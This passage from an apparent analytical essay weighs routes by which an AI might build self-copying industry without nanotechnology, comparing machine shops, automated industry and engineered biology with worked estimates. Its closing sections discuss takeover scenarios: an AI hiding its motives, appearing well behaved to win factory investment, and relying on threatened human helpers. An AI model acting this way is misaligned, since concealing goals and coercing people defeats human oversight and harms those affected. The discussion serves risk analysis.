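The third step is physically sound, since today's industry as a whole already makes its own equipment. But the post moves quickly from "possible" to "soon", and it relies on a copying time that could be wrong by a large factor. The phrase "similar practical implications" also obscures possible differences. A factory could eventually build the same things as nanotechnology but differ in how small it can start or how easily people would notice it.

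### Five things nanotechnology was meant to supply

The table separates these functions and compares four alternatives. "Machine shops" means proposed systems such as the Autofac, and "automated industry" means mines, power stations and factories in which robots would do all the physical work; neither exists yet.

| Function | Desktop printers | Machine shops | Automated industry | Engineered biology |
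|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small starting kit | No: the printer is small, but every copy needs bought motors and chips | Partly: 50 kg on paper, plus supplies for every copy | No: it needs mines, mills and chip foundries | Yes: one cell can be enough |
| Speed | No: copies wait for parts and people | Unknown: between weeks and years | Partly: probably a year or more per doubling | Yes for microbes, no for large bodies |
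| Independence from human industry | No: most of the difficult parts are imports | No: electronics and some materials are imports | Yes, once robots can do every remaining human job | Partly: it can grow unaided but cannot make most machinery |
| Concealment | Yes, but a few hidden printers achieve little | Only while there are few of them | No, though it can look like normal business | Partly: a flask is easy to hide, large ponds are not |
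| Better computers | No: printed logic is far too slow | No: it cannot make modern chips | Yes: foundries already make and improve them | No known method |

None of the alternatives supplies all five functions. Automated industry comes closest on independence and computers, which matter most for lasting power, but does worst on the starting kit and concealment. Biology has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nanotechnology is the only candidate anyone has described in detail for supplying all five functions with a single technology. The claim requires less than that, since capability can be large, fast and independent without being hidden or starting from something the size of a cell.

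### A small start is only useful with fast copying

One Autofac weighs as much as 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> of the billion-atom assemblers. Starting from a single assembler, the population would have to double about 61 times to match that mass. This would take 15 hours if it doubled every 15 minutes, but almost six years if it doubled every five weeks. A microscopic seed is therefore a handicap unless it copies itself very quickly, as very small machines in theory can.

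The speed has limits when the machines get large in total. Yudkowsky and Soares report that machines of the kind Drexler analysed could double every hour and live on sunlight and air. Sunlight averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. Even a perfect machine could therefore make no more than

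200 × 86,400 / 33,000,000 ≈ 0.5 kg

of carbon per square metre per day. A diamond film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs only 3.5 grams per square metre, so at 10% efficiency it could double in under two hours. Once the film covers the available ground, growth stops being exponential and each day adds the same amount, about 50 tonnes per square kilometre.

That would still be extremely fast by industrial standards, since the film would generate the energy used to make it within hours, while a solar panel takes about a year. So molecular machines, if they work, would be far faster than any ordinary factory. Whether a builder needs hours instead of years depends on what other people could do in the meantime.

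### Engineered biology as a middle route

Biology is the only one of the four alternatives that already copies itself from simple raw materials. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Algae can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes build any protein that the genetic instructions specify, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood.

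Information would not be a problem either. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* gives DNA's capacity as about 215 petabytes per gram. NASA's 34-gigabyte description of its lunar seed factory would fit in

34 × 10<sup>9</sup> / 215 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> grams,

or less than a millionth of a gram, compared with 166 tonnes of Minnick's punched plastic. The author imagines a social species, something like ants, whose inherited behaviour includes building a nuclear power station or a chip factory.

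But storing a plan in DNA is easy compared with making an organism carry it out. Nobody knows how to write a genome that produces a particular new body, let alone one that can weld. Jobs like welding are also hard for living tissue, because steel melts at about 1,500 °C and most proteins stop working far below the boiling point of water. An organism could build a furnace, as people do, but it would then need ordinary industrial machinery as well.

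Another reader suggested a less ambitious version, in which computers control the animals remotely. Small animals can double in number in one to three days on simple food, so in principle they could supply large numbers of "biorobots" without mining. Critics replied that fruit flies breed fast because they are tiny, and that they would have to merge into larger bodies to do heavy work. Millions of separate animals never do this in nature, and a large body made of fast-growing parts would also have trouble getting rid of its heat.

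The trend line that Freitas and Merkle fitted to living things supports the critics. For a body of 70 kg, the size of a human worker, it gives

1.78 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 70<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about 20 months. That is no better than the estimates for robot factories.

Microbes multiply quickly, but space limits their growth. One gram of algae that doubled every day would become 1,000 tonnes in a month, with 500 tonnes added on the last day alone. A good algae pond yields around 20 grams per square metre per day, so that last day's growth would need 25 square kilometres of pond. The algae could supply a lot of plastic, fuel or wood-like material, but not motors or power lines.

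For this reason, biology seems more useful as a supplement to industry than as a replacement. It could make bulk chemicals from air and water while machines handled metal. Cotra thinks an AI might also take a more direct biological route, directing people and robots in laboratory work until they produced small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves, perhaps before robot industry becomes self-sufficient. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible, since living tissue repairs itself in ways that steel and plastic cannot. But he thinks reproducing such abilities may require a quite different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

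### Better computers

Nanotechnology was also supposed to give an AI more computing power than chips could. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods, because rods were then easier to analyse than molecular electronics. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Drexler and Ralph Merkle, in a less cautious calculation four years later, estimated that a different design would produce 10,000 times less heat per operation.

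Large machines can make very small products. Chipmaking already achieves some of the precision expected of nanotechnology, using tools that weigh many tonnes and handle atoms in bulk. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the smallest parts of a modern transistor are less than a hundred atoms across, and that foundries can add material in layers one atom thick.

An AI that wanted its own computers would therefore still need a chip foundry, though it might accept a simpler one than people would. Engineers use elaborate optical machines to print chips because these can process some 200 wafers (discs of silicon) an hour. An electron beam can draw the same fine patterns with simpler equipment but far more slowly. If it took two days per wafer, matching one optical machine would take

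200 × 48 = 9,600

electron-beam machines. No company would choose this, but a builder that cared more about independence than cost might. It could also begin with the chips that already exist, which would run for years.

Physical capability does not strictly require better computers, but they matter because an AI that could improve its own hardware might also get better at designing everything else. Nanotechnology would be one way to extend a lead through better hardware, and ordinary chip development is another.

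### Why small self-sufficient systems lose to trade

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* argues that futurists expect far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, an assumption that runs through this whole debate. People evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and he suspects this still influences how we picture the future. Modern wealth, however, comes from towns and countries specialising and buying most of what they need from each other.

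One of Hanson's examples is "genie nanotech", a box that turns any design into a product. He put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP when he wrote, and the physical equipment for it at about 5%. Control over atoms would directly lower only the cost of that equipment. The box would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, which Hanson thought would require AI far beyond anything available in 2001. AI has since come much closer to that level. But full automation would also help an ordinary factory, so it isn't an advantage specific to molecular machines.

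Hanson mainly argues that technology makes connected producers more capable as well as isolated ones. In the past, he writes, smaller and more isolated regions grew more slowly. An isolated robot factory has to make its own bearings, lubricants and chips, while a rival that trades can buy them from specialists and concentrate on what it does best. He does not consider self-sufficient systems physically impossible, but he questions "whether people will choose to create them" because he expects the costs to deter them.

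This fits what happened to RepRap, whose owners could copy their printers but mostly bought new ones. It applies less well to someone who expects to lose access to trade. Ukraine has paid more for some domestic drone parts because China could cut off the supply of cheaper ones. An AI that expected a conflict with people might likewise accept slower growth in return for independence.

It wouldn't have to accept it at once, though. Suppose an isolated industry doubles every two years and a trading one doubles every year. After ten years, the isolated one has grown by a factor of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. The trading industry could grow for eight years, spend the last two making itself independent without growing at all, and still end up

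2<sup>8</sup> = 256

times its original size. So Hanson's argument doesn't rule out a large independent industry, but it suggests that the fastest way to build one is to depend on the rest of the world for most of that time.

Another reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* similarly concluded that machine shops spend little time equipping other machine shops because the wider economy does it faster. The reader asked why anyone should expect to go straight from no artificial replicators to one that outgrows the whole economy. A long period of machines that copy most of themselves and buy the rest seems more likely. A further reply gave a guess of about five years for a shop to make everything in it that a shop can make, with much of that time spent on repetitive work such as making screws.

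### What people could see, and what they could refuse

The most important practical difference from nanotechnology is that people would see the factories. An Autofac draws 3 kW, so 4,096 of them, the result of 12 doublings, would use about 12 megawatts, no more than an ordinary industrial site. Ten doublings later, more than four million would use about 12.6 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. At five weeks per doubling, this would happen about two years after the first machine. People would notice automated mines and steel mills even earlier.

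A slower and more visible build-up gives people time to respond. One reply to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* compares an AI that could grow new computers in a cupboard with one that has to build mines, factories and ships. If the second AI were only slightly more capable than people, people might get two or three chances to correct its goals instead of one.

However, people who can see a factory won't necessarily want to stop it. UBTECH and XPENG proudly announced their robot plants, and governments generally welcome such investment. An AI that relied on robot factories would therefore need to hide its reasons for wanting them, but not the factories. The same reply predicts that such an AI would seem extremely well behaved at first and would persuade investors and governments to build the factories.

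Human help could also make the build-up faster. Luisa Rodriguez describes an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI developments, imagines car factories switching to robots as they switched to weapons in wartime. The world makes about 90 million cars and trucks a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh 135 million tonnes, as much as 1.9 billion humanoids of 70 kg. Comparing by mass overstates how many robots the factories could make, because car plants don't make the precise joint motors and hands that humanoids need. But even 5% of that tonnage would give almost 100 million robots a year. By contrast, a stock of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would take ten years to reach 100 million.

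Converting the car industry would require the agreement of its owners, many governments, and workers at the factories and their suppliers. In Kokotajlo's account, competition would motivate the conversion, since whoever first built a robot economy would gain a huge economic and military advantage. So the fast route that avoids nanotechnology depends on years of cooperation from people who could in principle withdraw it.

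People's bargaining power would shrink as robots took over more of the work. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs able to do without people entirely could exist within five years. She describes these AIs running on ordinary hardware at first, and mentions microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours only as a possible later replacement for that hardware.

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take control while still relying on people for some important physical jobs. She points out that workers can refuse to run an industry that needs tens of millions of them, but if it needs only a few thousand, willing helpers or people under threat might be enough. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the system, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could replace those people.
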